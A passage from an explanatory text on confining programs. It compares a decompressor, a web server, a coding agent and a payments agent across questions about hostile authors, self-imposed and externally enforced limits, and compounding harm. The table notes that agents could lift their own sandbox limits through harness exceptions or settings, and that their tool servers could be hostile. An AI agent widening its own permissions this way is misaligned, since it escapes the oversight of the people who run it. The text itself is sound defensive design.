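The table applies the six questions to four programs. The decompressor comes from a distributor Ana trusts and runs on her own computer. The web server handles customers' data for a company. The coding agent is a commercial product whose harness can grant exceptions to its sandbox. The payments agent shares a bank account with other agents and has no tool for running code.

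| | Decompressor | Web server | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the author be hostile? | Unlikely | Unlikely for the server, possible for its add-ons | Unlikely for the agent, possible for its skills and tool servers | Unlikely for the agent, possible for its tool servers |
| Can the program lift the limit? | No | Its privileged process isn't fully confined | Yes, through exceptions | Yes, if it can change the harness's settings |
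| Do the author's interests differ from the user's? | No | No | Possibly, over how the maker uses the code it receives | Possibly, if the maker earns a fee on each payment |
| Could an attacker target the kernel? | Yes, but Ana opens few archives from strangers | Yes, because strangers can reach the server all day | Yes, because the agent runs code that nobody has reviewed | Unlikely |
| Can harm add up across programs? | No | Yes, if several servers share a database | Yes, if several agents change the same project | Yes, through the shared account |
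| Is permitted content dangerous? | Yes, an unpacked file may contain malware | Yes, a page may reveal a customer's data | Yes, its code later runs with the developer's rights | Yes, an invoice may be false |
| What should it limit itself? | Writing outside `out`, using the network and starting programs | Opening unneeded files and starting programs once it begins serving | Where commands can write and connect | The size of each payment and the daily total |
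| What should others enforce? | Nothing more at home, apart from a malware scan of unpacked programs | An administrator policy for every process and a database login limited to the necessary records | A virtual machine around the agent and its harness, narrow credentials and a person's review of the code | A daily total and list of payees at the bank, and a person's approval of new payees and large sums |

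Whether someone else must enforce a program's limits depends on where the program runs. In 2025, the XZ Utils project fixed a flaw in its decompression code that could at least crash the program when it read invalid data. Such a flaw matters more on a mail server that unpacks every attachment, so a company should run the decompressor there in a virtual machine with no network access and no files except the attachment.
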